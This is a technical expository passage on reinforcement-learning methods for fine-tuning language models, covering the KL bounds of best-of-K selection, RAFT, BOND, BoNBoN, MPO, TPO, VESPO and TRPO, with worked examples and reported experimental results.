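Many earlier papers treated the formula as the exact KL divergence. It is exact only when rewards have a continuous range and every output has a different reward. Language models have discrete outputs, so the formula overstates the KL divergence, and the question is by how much.

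Beirami and colleagues show that the formula can overstate the KL without limit. If a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-K converges on the better one as K grows, and the KL approaches log 2 ≈ 0.69 while the formula's value keeps rising. In the running example, the KL can never exceed log 10 ≈ 2.30, its value when the model always produces C. They also prove that the gap between the formula and the true KL is at most 2K(K − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. For K = 32, this guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 nats if no output has a probability above about 5 in a million. A long free-form reply will usually meet that condition, but an answer to "What is the capital of France?" will not. For short-answer prompts like this, they found that the formula gave values well above their closer estimates with Gemma 9B, a Google language model, even at K ≈ 20.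 Published curves of reward against KL that rely on the formula therefore make best-of-K look slightly worse than it is.

Ties create a similar gap. If a fixed rule breaks them, such as preferring the shorter reply, the outputs again have a strict order and the derivation still holds. If ties are broken at random, tied outputs keep their relative probabilities, and Mroueh's proof still gives the bound with an extra step that draws an output from those sharing the winning reward. But the KL can then be far smaller than the bound. If a checker passes B and C and fails A, best-of-4 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.13, 0.65 and 0.22. The KL is 0.48 nats, and it can't exceed log 2.5 ≈ 0.92 for any K. In general, selection by a pass-or-fail reward can't raise the KL above log(1/p), where p is the model's pass rate on that prompt before selection.

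### Comparison with the exponential tilt

The exponential tilt has the highest mean reward for a given KL, so it is a benchmark for best-of-K. At 0.52 nats, the tilt of the running example has β ≈ 0.76 and probabilities of 0.19, 0.36 and 0.45. Its mean reward is 1.26, compared with 1.21 for best-of-4 at the same KL.

At the same divergence, best-of-4 takes more probability away from A, the worst output, while the tilt adds more to C, the best. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why. When repeated samples are unlikely, best-of-K is almost exactly a tilt with log F(y) in place of the reward and β = 1/(K − 1). The logarithm is steep for low-ranked outputs and nearly flat at the top, so best-of-K is better at avoiding bad outputs than at finding exceptional ones. In the example, log F rises by 0.41 from A to B but only by 0.11 from B to C, although the rewards are evenly spaced.

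Preference data often show only which of two answers is better, so the size of a reward difference may mean little. The natural measure is then the win rate, the probability that the new policy's output beats one from the reference, with ties counting half. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, prove that the policy with the highest win rate for a given KL tilts the reference by the rank F(y) itself. In the idealised continuous case, best-of-K has a win rate of K/(K + 1), which is at most one percentage point below the optimum for the same KL. The gap is largest at K = 2.

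Beirami and colleagues show that K/(K + 1) is only an upper limit on the win rate of best-of-K when outputs are discrete. Best-of-K can still be close to optimal. In the running example, best-of-4 has a win rate of 76.0%, and the highest win rate any policy can achieve at the same KL is 76.1%. The tilt of the raw reward has a win rate of 75.4%, slightly lower than best-of-4, but its mean reward is slightly higher.

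Mroueh proves an upper bound on the gain in mean reward that holds for any training method. If rewards under the reference model have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most σ√(2 KL). When the rewards are normally distributed, the tilt reaches this bound, and best-of-32 raises the mean by about 2.07σ, which is about 93% of the 2.23σ bound at 2.50 nats.

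At the values of K that RAFT uses, direct calculations of win rate and reward are better evidence than results for large K. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-K approaches the tilt when outputs are long sequences of independent symbols and K grows exponentially with their length. Mroueh gives a version for finite K and bounded rewards, but its constants are large. For the running example, it gives an upper bound of roughly 400 nats on the divergence between best-of-4 and the corresponding tilt, while the actual divergence is 0.41 nats.

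*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces the rule of always taking the highest-reward sample with a random choice among the K samples, weighted by exp(reward / temperature). As K grows, the distribution of the chosen sample converges to the exponential tilt at that temperature, with a KL error that shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The drawback is that the result depends on the scale of the rewards, whereas ordinary best-of-K depends only on their ranking.

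Filtering by a fixed threshold, as ReST does, raises the win rate less than best-of-K does for the same KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues show that keeping only the outputs in the top fraction w gives a KL divergence of log(1/w) nats and a win rate of 1 − w/2. At 0.64 nats, the win rate is 74%, compared with 80% for best-of-4 in the continuous case.

### What repeated rounds add up to

Because T exact rounds of best-of-K are equivalent to one round of best-of-K^T, putting K^T in place of K in the single-round bound limits the total drift:

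$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le T\log K-1+K^{-T}$$

For the running example with K = 4:

| Exact rounds | Equivalent single K | Probability of C | Mean reward | KL from previous model | KL from reference | Bound on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.34 | 1.21 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.81 | 1.81 | 0.51 | 1.62 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.999 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.29 | 3.17 |

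Best-of-K selection limits how far the model can move in one round, but the bound on its total movement grows with every round. At K = 32, a single round can move the model at most 2.50 nats from the previous round's model, and each round after the first adds about log 32 ≈ 3.47 nats to the bound on the total. Ten rounds allow up to 33.7 nats, at which a typical output of the final model would be hundreds of trillions of times as probable as it was at the start.

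It is harder to establish how far RAFT moves a model in practice. Dong and colleagues report KL only as plotted curves, and only for K = 8, where exact fitting over the 15 to 18 rounds they ran would allow 30 to 36 nats. Their rewards offer an indirect check. With sampling and testing both at a temperature of 0.7, the final model reached a reward of 2.198, while the starting model's best-of-8 replies reached 3.41, so the whole run gained less reward than one exact round would have. If the rewards for each prompt roughly follow a bell curve, the run's gain needs only about 0.3 nats. The real drift could be much larger, because fine-tuning also changes a model in ways that don't affect its reward.

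The batch size explains much of the shortfall. Each round trains on 2,048 of the 82,147 prompts, so 18 rounds cover at most 45% of them. Exact compounding assumes that the model learns the winners' distribution for a prompt and then samples again for that same prompt. In RAFT, most prompts never come up, so any improvement on them has to carry over from others. A prompt that does come up supplies only one winner, which is little information about a whole distribution. Dong and colleagues found that at temperature 0.7 the reward on test prompts was much lower than in training, which suggests that the gains carried over only partly.

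Imperfect fitting can also limit how far the model moves. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on best-of-8 samples with the ordinary supervised loss and saw only marginal improvement over the reference model. They note that the loss has the right minimum but uses data inefficiently. Finally, RAFT stops when the reward levels off, long before selection alone would stop moving the model. None of these limits is guaranteed to hold, since a larger batch, more epochs or a longer run would each let the model move further.

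### Loss of diversity

Repeated selection eventually removes variety, though the first round doesn't always do so. In the running example, the reference has an entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread, of 0.90 nats. One exact round raises it to 0.97 because selection takes probability from the dominant output A. Over the next two rounds it falls to 0.48 and then 0.01 as probability concentrates on C. When there are many distinct outputs, variety falls from the first round. Half of all best-of-32 winners come from the top 2.1% of the model's outputs, and after two exact rounds half come from the top 0.07%.

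Reverse KL barely reflects this. Mroueh's bound on the forward KL, the direction that penalises lost outputs, is K − 1 − log K. At K = 32 that is 27.5 nats, compared with 2.50 nats for reverse KL.

Sampling temperature also affects how far the model moves. Sampling at temperature λ raises each token's probability to the power 1/λ and rescales, so a value below 1 favours outputs that are already common. If A, B and C are single tokens, λ = 0.7 turns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. Best-of-4 then selects C 20% of the time instead of 34%, and two exact rounds raise C's probability to 0.47 instead of 0.81. In this example, low temperature slows the move away from A, which is common but mediocre. Low temperature also narrows the model without any selection. Ten rounds of exact training on samples drawn at 0.7 would raise the original probabilities to a power of about 35.

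The example puts low temperatures at a disadvantage because the reference model's most common output is also its worst. In the LLaMA-7B runs, by contrast, the starting model's best-of-8 replies had a mean reward of 3.41 at temperature λ = 0.7 and 2.48 at λ = 1.0. The lower temperature reduced variety, as measured by both MSTTR and the share of distinct word pairs. Dong and colleagues therefore suggest using the highest temperature that still gives sensible text, with a larger K to recover the lost reward.

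Those measures count words across replies to many different prompts, so a model that always gave the same answer to a given prompt could still score well. The increase at λ = 1.0 therefore doesn't show that RAFT avoided the narrowing that the theory predicts. Testing that would require several replies to the same prompt.

### Training a model to match best-of-K

Using best-of-K to answer users multiplies the compute needed for generation by K. Several methods instead train a model whose single output follows the best-of-K distribution. One round of RAFT already trains the model toward this distribution, and newer methods change how the model learns it.

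BOND, from Google DeepMind, estimates F(y) for an output by drawing other samples for the same prompt and counting how many score no higher. It then minimises the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted sum of the two KL divergences between the model and best-of-K. The forward part is RAFT's supervised loss on winners. The reverse part is a reinforcement learning update on the model's own samples, with the estimated rank as the reward. Sessa and colleagues tested BOND on news summaries, using a T5 language model, K = 8 and 16 samples per prompt to estimate ranks. Weighting the two parts equally reduced both divergences and raised the outputs' ranks about as much as reverse KL alone did. Forward KL alone raised them less, which fits the weak results of plain fine-tuning in Gui and colleagues' experiments.

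A large K makes BOND harder to run because errors in the estimated rank grow with the power K − 1. The iterative version therefore uses a small K, such as 2, and periodically replaces the model that supplies the target with the current one. This compounds as it does in RAFT, so the target also drifts further with every replacement. Sessa and colleagues report that their practical version, J-BOND, gave Gemma models more reward for a given KL than standard reinforcement learning did, and better results on several benchmarks.

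BoNBoN, by Gui and colleagues, also learns from the worst of the K samples. Under the exact best-of-K policy, the log-probability gap between the best and worst samples is larger than under the reference model by an average of (K − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1)), or about 18.1 nats for K = 8. BoNBoN trains the model towards that gap and adds a supervised loss on the best sample. Without the supervised loss, a model can widen the gap by making both samples less probable, and in their experiments the lost probability tended to shift to very long replies.

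On dialogue prompts, BoNBoN with K = 8 won about 85% of comparisons with its starting model, close to the 89% that exact best-of-8 would achieve, with little change in reply length. Versions of DPO and the related method IPO that had similar win rates nearly doubled the average length. The same reward model ranked the training samples and scored the results, so the experiment tests how well BoNBoN copies best-of-8, not whether people would prefer its replies.

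Variational best-of-N (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) fits the same target with reverse KL alone. More recent work keeps best-of-K at inference and trains the model to produce good sets of candidates. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes this approach, inference-aware fine-tuning, which applies the training loss to the selected output instead of to each sample. The model learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, and the balance shifts towards variety as K grows, because selecting among near-identical candidates gains little.

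## How MPO builds a target distribution and fits the model to it

Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) uses rewards to set how much a model learns from each sample, whereas RAFT and its relatives use them to choose which samples it learns from. Each MPO update first computes a target distribution that favours better outputs but stays within a set KL divergence of the old policy. It then trains the network towards that target, under a separate limit on how far the network may move. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues at DeepMind developed the method to control simulated bodies (*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, 2018), and researchers have since adapted its central idea to language models.

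### Reinforcement learning as inference

Abdolmaleki and colleagues treat policy improvement as a problem of statistical inference. They ask which actions a policy most likely took, given that it succeeded, rather than the usual reinforcement learning question of which actions will earn the most reward. They trace this approach to Dayan and Hinton's 1997 work on expectation–maximisation for reinforcement learning.

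Suppose that an output with reward r counts as a success with probability proportional to exp(r/α), for some temperature α > 0. Up to a constant, the log-probability that policy π succeeds is the left-hand side of

$$\log\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\,r(x,y)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

The inequality holds for every distribution q over outputs. Multiplying the right-hand side by α gives the KL-regularised objective with π in place of the reference model, so the two sides are equal when q is the exponential tilt of π at temperature α. Zhong and colleagues use the same kind of bound for outputs that a checker accepts or rejects, and here it covers graded rewards. The E-step improves q with π fixed, and the M-step improves π with q fixed.

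In a control task, an action also affects later rewards. Abdolmaleki and colleagues therefore replace r with an action value Q(s, a), the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy. A second network learns Q from stored experience. If a chatbot's whole answer is treated as one action, the reward model's score can serve as Q.

Relative entropy policy search (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) solves a similar first-step problem but reweights states and actions together. MPO reweights only the actions within each state. Because the learned Q-function can score any action, MPO can compare many candidate actions for the same state without trying each one in the simulator.

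### The E-step and its temperature

Rewards and KL divergences have no common scale, which makes a fixed α hard to choose. Abdolmaleki and colleagues instead set a hard limit ε on the divergence and derive the temperature from it. For one prompt, the E-step solves

$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\,r(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}})\le\varepsilon$$

The solution is the exponential tilt of the old policy, q(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/η), at the temperature η that minimises the dual function

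$$g(\eta)=\eta\,\varepsilon+\eta\log\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\eta}$$

Every value of g is an upper bound on the mean reward the E-step can achieve. At temperature η, the KL-regularised objective can't exceed η log Z, so no q within the KL limit ε can have a mean reward above η log Z + ηε, which is g(η). The tilted distribution reaches the lowest of these bounds.

In the running example, outputs A, B and C have old probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With ε = 0.05, the ceiling is 0.82 at η = 1 and 0.80 at η = 5. It reaches its minimum of 0.72 near η = 2.3. The tilt at that temperature gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18, with a mean reward of 0.72.

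Gradient descent can find this temperature because g is convex, with slope ε − KL(q ‖ π_old). When the KL divergence exceeds ε, the slope is negative, so gradient descent raises the temperature and q moves closer to π_old. The temperature falls when the divergence is below ε.

MPO averages the logarithmic term over the states in a batch, so all the states share one temperature and the limit applies to their average divergence. With a language model, the target would move further than average from the current model on prompts whose outputs differ widely in reward, and would not move at all on prompts whose outputs all score the same. Doubling every reward doubles the temperature η and leaves the target unchanged. MPO, like RAFT, is therefore insensitive to the units of the reward, but its target still depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards.

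### The M-step and its separate limit

The target q is a set of weights on samples, and the M-step turns it into a network by weighted maximum likelihood. With K outputs sampled from the old policy for a prompt, the weights and the loss are

$$w_j=\frac{e^{r_j/\eta}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{r_k/\eta}},\qquad L=-\sum_{j=1}^{K}w_j\log\pi(y_j\mid x)$$

The weights don't include the old policy's probabilities because sampling has already accounted for them. The loss is the supervised fine-tuning loss, except that some examples count more than others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Murphy's overview of the field, describes this step as projecting the target back onto the policies that the network can represent.

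The M-step also requires KL(π_old ‖ π) to stay below a separate limit. Abdolmaleki and colleagues derive this constraint from a prior belief that the new parameters are close to the current ones. Maximising likelihood together with a prior is called maximum a posteriori estimation, which gives the method its name.

A limit on the target alone would not be enough, because the target covers only the sampled states and actions. Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *V-MPO*, point out that the network's behaviour elsewhere depends on how it generalises, and only the M-step limit restrains that directly. Abdolmaleki and colleagues add that the limit reduces overfitting to the samples. It also gives some protection against errors in the learned values. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which used MPO to train agents, justifies the limit by saying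 that the policy should not change too quickly in response to a Q-function that may be wrong.

If the model can represent any distribution, the solution to the limited M-step is a weighted average of the old policy and the target. In the example, the KL divergence between the old policy and the target, in the direction the M-step uses, is 0.046 nats. With a limit of 0.01 nats, the new policy moves about 45% of the way to the target, which gives probabilities of 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14 and a mean reward of 0.60.

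Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that the second limit greatly increased stability. When Song and colleagues removed it, the agent learned poorly on a task where a simulated humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom uses camera images to run and jump over gaps. In continuous control, both teams separately limit changes to the policy's average action and to the spread of its actions. Abdolmaleki and colleagues allow 0.1 nats for the average and only 0.0001 for the spread, so that the policy can change quickly without losing the variety it needs for exploration.

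*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* also proves that an idealised variant of MPO never lowers its KL-regularised objective. The proof assumes exact action values, sufficiently small steps and no prior on the parameters, so it doesn't cover the version tested in the paper.

### How small steps add up

As with the repeated β = 1 tilt, limiting each MPO update doesn't limit the total drift. The drift has a simple form if the M-step fits its target exactly and the temperature stays at η. Each update then multiplies an output's probability by exp(r/η) and renormalises, so after n updates

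$$\pi_n(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,n\,r(x,y)/\eta}$$

This is a single tilt of the starting policy at temperature η/n. Ten updates at 2.3 are equivalent to one at 0.23:

| Updates at η = 2.3 | Equivalent temperature | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
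| 5 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 1.65 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.96 | 2.09 |

Each update moves the policy by at most 0.06 nats, but after ten updates the KL from the starting policy is 2.09 nats, close to the 2.30 of a model that produces only C. The second update quadruples this KL because, for small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance. If MPO instead solves for the temperature again at each update and uses the full 0.05 nats, the probability of C passes 0.99 after eight updates.

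The equivalence is exact only when rewards don't depend on the policy, as with a fixed reward model that scores whole answers. In control tasks, action values change as the policy improves, so the accumulated tilts are based on different values. Unlimited drift may be harmless for a simulated robot, whose random starting policy has nothing worth keeping. A chatbot needs a separate penalty for moving away from the reference model if its developers want to preserve what it learned earlier.

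### RAFT as the zero-temperature case

As η falls towards zero, the weight on the highest-reward sample approaches 1 and the weighted loss becomes RAFT's loss on that sample. If the E-step treats the K samples as equally likely, moving all the weight to one of them gives a KL divergence of log K nats. When the limit ε is at least log K, the best target therefore puts all the weight on the highest-reward sample. RAFT with K = 32 corresponds to ε of at least 3.47 nats and no M-step limit, while Abdolmaleki and colleagues used ε = 0.1.

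Suppose four samples in the running example are A, A, B and C. RAFT trains on C alone. At η = 2.3, MPO gives the two copies of A a combined weight of 0.34, B a weight of 0.26 and C a weight of 0.40. Averaging over all possible sets of four samples gives the policy that exact fitting would produce:

| Weights on four samples | A | B | C | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
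| Soft, η = 2.3 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Winner only (RAFT) | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.21 |
| Exact tilt, η = 2.3 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

The soft row shows the distribution that soft best-of-n sampling produces, so as K grows it approaches the exact tilt, whereas RAFT's selection keeps getting stricter.

Soft weights let every sample contribute in proportion to its quality, so a sample that scores slightly better than the others no longer counts as much as one that scores far better. If all the samples for a prompt score the same, the weights are equal and training on them changes nothing on average. The drawbacks are that each round improves the model less and that the weights depend on the size of the gaps between rewards. RAFT uses only the ranking, which is a reason to prefer it when a developer trusts a reward model to order answers but not to measure how far apart they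 are.

V-MPO, Song and colleagues' variant, lies between the two. It learns the value of each state, which is the expected future reward from that state, instead of a value for every action. An action's advantage is the observed return minus the state value, and V-MPO weights state–action pairs by exp(advantage/η) across the whole batch. It works mostly with fresh samples from a recent policy, whereas MPO reuses a large store of old experience.

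V-MPO also discards the half of the batch with the lowest advantages before computing the weights, which Song and colleagues say improved learning substantially. Because V-MPO also sets its temperature on the better half, the first limit, ε, applies to the distance from that half rather than from the full old policy. When all samples have different advantages, the selection adds log 2, about 0.69 nats, which ε doesn't include. The M-step limit still uses the full batch, and Song and colleagues kept it below 0.1 nats in their game experiments, so that limit is what keeps the network near its old behaviour.

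### Results in control and games

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested MPO on the DeepMind Control Suite, simulated tasks ranging from balancing a pole to running with a humanoid body. They kept MPO's optimisation settings fixed across tasks and ran each experiment with ten random seeds. On average, MPO needed fewer than 1,000 trajectories, or about a million samples, to reach its best performance. PPO took about ten times as long in several tasks. On a harder obstacle course for a two-legged walker, PPO needed about a million trajectories to find a good policy, while MPO did at least as well with about 70,000.

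PPO discards its samples after each update, so much of that gap reflects MPO's reuse of old data. The ablations better isolate the effect of the update. One ablation replaced the automatically tuned KL limit with a manually set bonus for randomness but kept the same method of learning values. It performed well when the researchers tuned the bonus for each task but became unstable when they used one setting for all tasks. Replacing the sample-based target with a second network reduced final performance only slightly but slowed learning.

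"Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation" also tested MPO on five Atari games with the same KL limits. MPO tied the strongest comparison method on Pong and scored lower on the other four games, for example 360.5 against 748 on Breakout. The paper presents these results as a proof of concept for discrete actions, the kind a language model takes.

Song and colleagues trained single agents to play all 57 games in an Atari benchmark, using 24 different settings of V-MPO. Every run scored higher than the best run of IMPALA, an earlier policy-gradient method whose settings had evolved during training. V-MPO's median score passed the human level after about 4 billion frames. On a simulated humanoid with 22 degrees of freedom, V-MPO reached a higher final score than MPO, but MPO learned from far fewer samples.

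V-MPO and IMPALA both scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Venture*, two of the 57 games. Reweighting can't reinforce successes that the policy never samples, and best-of-K selection has the same limit. The simulator supplied the true score in all these tasks, so the results are little evidence of how MPO behaves when a reward model has errors to exploit.

### Target Policy Optimization

MPO's learned values and temperature search are unnecessary when a scorer can grade a group of complete answers. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, builds the target directly on the K sampled answers. TPO, as he calls the method, first rescales the current model's probabilities for those answers so that they sum to 1 within the group. It then standardises their rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, giving scores u_i, and computes

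$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{\mathrm{old}}\,e^{u_i/\eta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j^{\mathrm{old}}\,e^{u_j/\eta}},\qquad L=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}q_i\log p_i$$

with η = 1 throughout the main experiments. The derivative of the loss with respect to answer i's log-probability is p_i − q_i. For a group containing A, B and C once each, the standardised scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the target is 0.216, 0.367 and 0.417, and the initial gradient is 0.384, −0.067 and −0.317. Gradient descent lowers A and raises the other two until p equals q, and then it stops. The weighted likelihood in RAFT and MPO has no such stopping point for a given set of samples, since every sample with positive weight keeps pushing its own probability up.

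The gradient sums to zero, so TPO shifts probability between the sampled answers but does not specify their combined probability. TPO also has no equivalent of ε. When one answer out of K succeeds, standardisation multiplies its odds relative to a failed answer by exp(K/√(K − 1)), which is about 21 for K = 8 and 3,200 for K = 64. A larger group therefore produces a much stronger update, limited only by the number and size of the gradient steps.

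Kaddour's most striking results come from a task with a very sparse reward. A two-layer transformer must apply a fixed rule to a short sequence of binary symbols, and it is rewarded only if the whole output is correct. The table gives the percentage of outputs with any mistake after training. In the first four columns, every method uses the same number of prompts. In the last column, PPO gets as many total samples as the methods that draw eight per prompt.

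| Method | Length 7 | Length 8 | Length 9 | Length 10 | Length 10, equal samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | 6.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 19.0 |
| GRPO | 14.5 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 50.4 | 48.7 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 66.6 | 92.5 | over 95 | over 95 | over 95 |
| PPO | 12.0 | 26.3 | 90.6 | over 95 | over 95 |

At length 10, TPO makes errors in 7.4% of outputs and GRPO in 50.4%, but the size of the gap is uncertain. TPO's error rises from 7.4% to 19.0% between the two comparisons, although by Kaddour's description only methods that take a single sample per prompt should change. GRPO is also sensitive to how many times it trains on each batch. In a separate test at length 8 with groups of 32, its error was 37.6% with two passes, 6.3% with four and 1.1% with 16, while TPO's stayed below 2.3% throughout. The main comparison used four passes, so a better-tuned GRPO might close part of the gap.

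Kaddour also tested a target without the old policy's probabilities, q_i ∝ exp(u_i). At length 10, its error exceeded 99%. The formula suggests that this happened because of groups with no correct output. A random output of length 10 is correct about once in 1,024 attempts, so at the start nearly every group of eight contains only failures, and all its standardised scores are zero. If the formula includes the old policy, the target for such a group equals the current policy, and the first gradient step on that group does nothing. Without the old policy, the target is uniform, so the model learns to make eight wrong answers equally probable, even though the rewards give no evidence for that change.

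Most of these tasks are tiny. A binary sequence of length 10 has only 1,024 possible values, and Kaddour's other tests include choosing among 100 actions and classifying handwritten digits. He also trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, with 16 answers per prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, TPO learned faster than GRPO at first, but both finished at about 85–87%. On graph-colouring puzzles, TPO reached a score of about 0.96 with both models. GRPO reached 0.81 with the distilled model and stayed near zero for 300 steps with Qwen3-1.7B.

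The puzzle scores come from training prompts, not held-out ones. Kaddour mentions a KL penalty only for GSM8K, so GRPO apparently ran on the puzzles without one, although his small experiments show that it needs one. The language-model results are therefore promising but don't yet establish a general advantage, and Kaddour says models of 7 billion parameters or more remain to be tested. A related preference-based version of MPO also learns from rejected answers.

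### VESPO and samples from an outdated policy

All these updates assume that the samples come from the policy being improved, or from one close to it. Large training systems often break this assumption by generating a big batch of answers and then updating the model many times before generating more. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use an MPO-like derivation in *VESPO* to decide how much weight to give these outdated samples.

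Let μ be the policy that generated an answer and W = π/μ its probability ratio under the current policy. Multiplying each sample's gradient by W corrects for the mismatch on average. But W is a product over tokens, so a ratio of just 1.01 per token grows to about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, and a few such answers can dominate an update. Shen and colleagues look for a distribution Q that stays near μ in KL divergence, leans towards answers with a high W, and keeps the average W below a limit. The solution is

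$$Q(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \mu(y\mid x)\,W^{a}\,e^{-\lambda W}$$

where a sets the strength of the lean and λ enforces the limit. This is an exponential tilt with log W in the place of MPO's reward. The reward itself enters later, through an ordinary policy gradient, and no M-step fits the model to Q. VESPO therefore shares MPO's mathematics but has a different purpose.

Each answer's gradient is multiplied by W^c₁ exp(c₂(1 − W)). This weight is 1 when the two policies agree. Shen and colleagues use c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 3 for better-than-average answers, so the weight falls to 0.20 once such an answer has doubled in probability. For worse-than-average answers they use c₁ = 3 and c₂ = 2, so the weight falls to 0.34 once the answer has halved in probability. The update therefore shrinks when an answer has already moved in the intended direction. GRPO's clipping has a similar effect, but it applies a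 sharp cut-off to each token.

They trained three models on mathematics problems, making eight updates per batch of samples, and averaged accuracy over four benchmarks. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only some of its 30 billion parameters for each token, VESPO scored 70.0%, against 59.1% for the best of the three baselines in the main comparison. In a separate test on the same model, BAPO, which adjusts PPO's clipping range during training, scored 63.6%, 6.4 points below VESPO. On Qwen3-8B, VESPO tied with the best baseline at 60.9%, and on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model it led by 1.5 points. With 64 updates per batch, VESPO still scored 61.8% on the largest model, while GRPO fell to 48.6%.

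Shen and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by average accuracy, so the scores are somewhat optimistic for every method and don't show what happened later in runs that collapsed. But they tested much larger models on harder problems than Kaddour did, and VESPO's advantage grows when samples are more outdated, as expected from its design.

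## How TRPO bounds the risk of a policy update

Samples from the old policy become less reliable for evaluating a new policy as the two policies diverge. In the running example, outputs A, B and C have old probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose a developer has ten samples from this policy and wants to estimate the mean reward of a policy that always produces C. The standard correction multiplies each sampled reward by the output's new probability divided by its old one, which is 10 for C and 0 for A and B. The estimate is correct on average, at 2, but a single estimate can be far off. The ten samples have a 35% chance of containing no C, which makes the estimate 0, and a 26% chance of containing at least two, which makes it 4 or more.

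The problem is worse for long answers because the ratio is a product over tokens. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) estimates improvement without this product. It proves a limit on the estimate's error and uses that limit to justify keeping each update small.

### The performance-difference identity

Let v(s) be the mean final reward when the old policy continues from the partial answer s. The advantage of the next token y_t is the change in this value that the token brings, A(s_t, y_t) = v(s_{t+1}) − v(s_t). Over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel, and the advantages add up to the answer's reward minus the old policy's mean reward for the prompt. Averaging over answers from a new policy π gives

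$$\bar r(\pi)-\bar r(\pi_{\mathrm{old}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\sum_t A(s_t,y_t)$$

where r̄ is a policy's mean reward. Kakade and Langford published this performance-difference identity in 2002. They proved it for tasks that can give a reward at every step, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less and the advantage at step t carries a weight of γ^t.

The identity is exact however far apart the two policies are. In the running example the advantages are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so always producing C gains 1.5. The identity also implies that a new policy can't be worse than the old one if its average advantage is non-negative in every state. But when the advantages are estimated and the network is imperfect, the average will almost always be negative in some states.

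### The surrogate objective

The identity can't guide training directly, because it averages over partial answers that the new policy would write, and the samples came from the old one. Schulman and colleagues therefore keep the old policy's partial answers and correct only the choice of the next token:

$$L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\sum_t \frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}\,A(s_t,y_t)$$

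The surrogate objective predicts how much the mean reward will rise. It needs one probability ratio per token instead of a product of many. Its value and gradient are both correct at the old policy, so a small enough step that raises the surrogate also raises the true mean reward. The gradient alone doesn't determine how small the step has to be.

The surrogate is exact in the running example because there is only one decision, so we need an example with two decisions to show its error. Suppose a model writes a two-term sum and puts a minus sign before each term independently with probability 0.1. The reward is 1 if exactly one term has a minus sign and 0 otherwise, so the mean reward is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Under the old policy, adding either sign usually helps because the other is usually missing. The surrogate therefore gives credit for adding both.

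| New probability of each minus sign | Predicted mean reward | True mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.62 | 0 |

The prediction is accurate when the policy changes little. Maximising it without limiting the change would produce a model that always writes both signs and is never right.

### A lower bound on improvement

In the table, the error is twice the square of the change in probability: 0.02 for a change of 0.1 and 0.32 for a change of 0.4. Schulman and colleagues prove that the error is at most of this order in general. Let α be the largest total variation between the two policies in any state. If both policies use the same random numbers, one can arrange for them to choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α in each state. They then pass through identical states until they first disagree. The surrogate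 counts the advantage of that first disagreement correctly, so an error requires at least two disagreements, and the chance of two is roughly proportional to α². Summing over time gives

$$\bar r(\pi)\ \ge\ \bar r(\pi_{\mathrm{old}})+L(\pi)-\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

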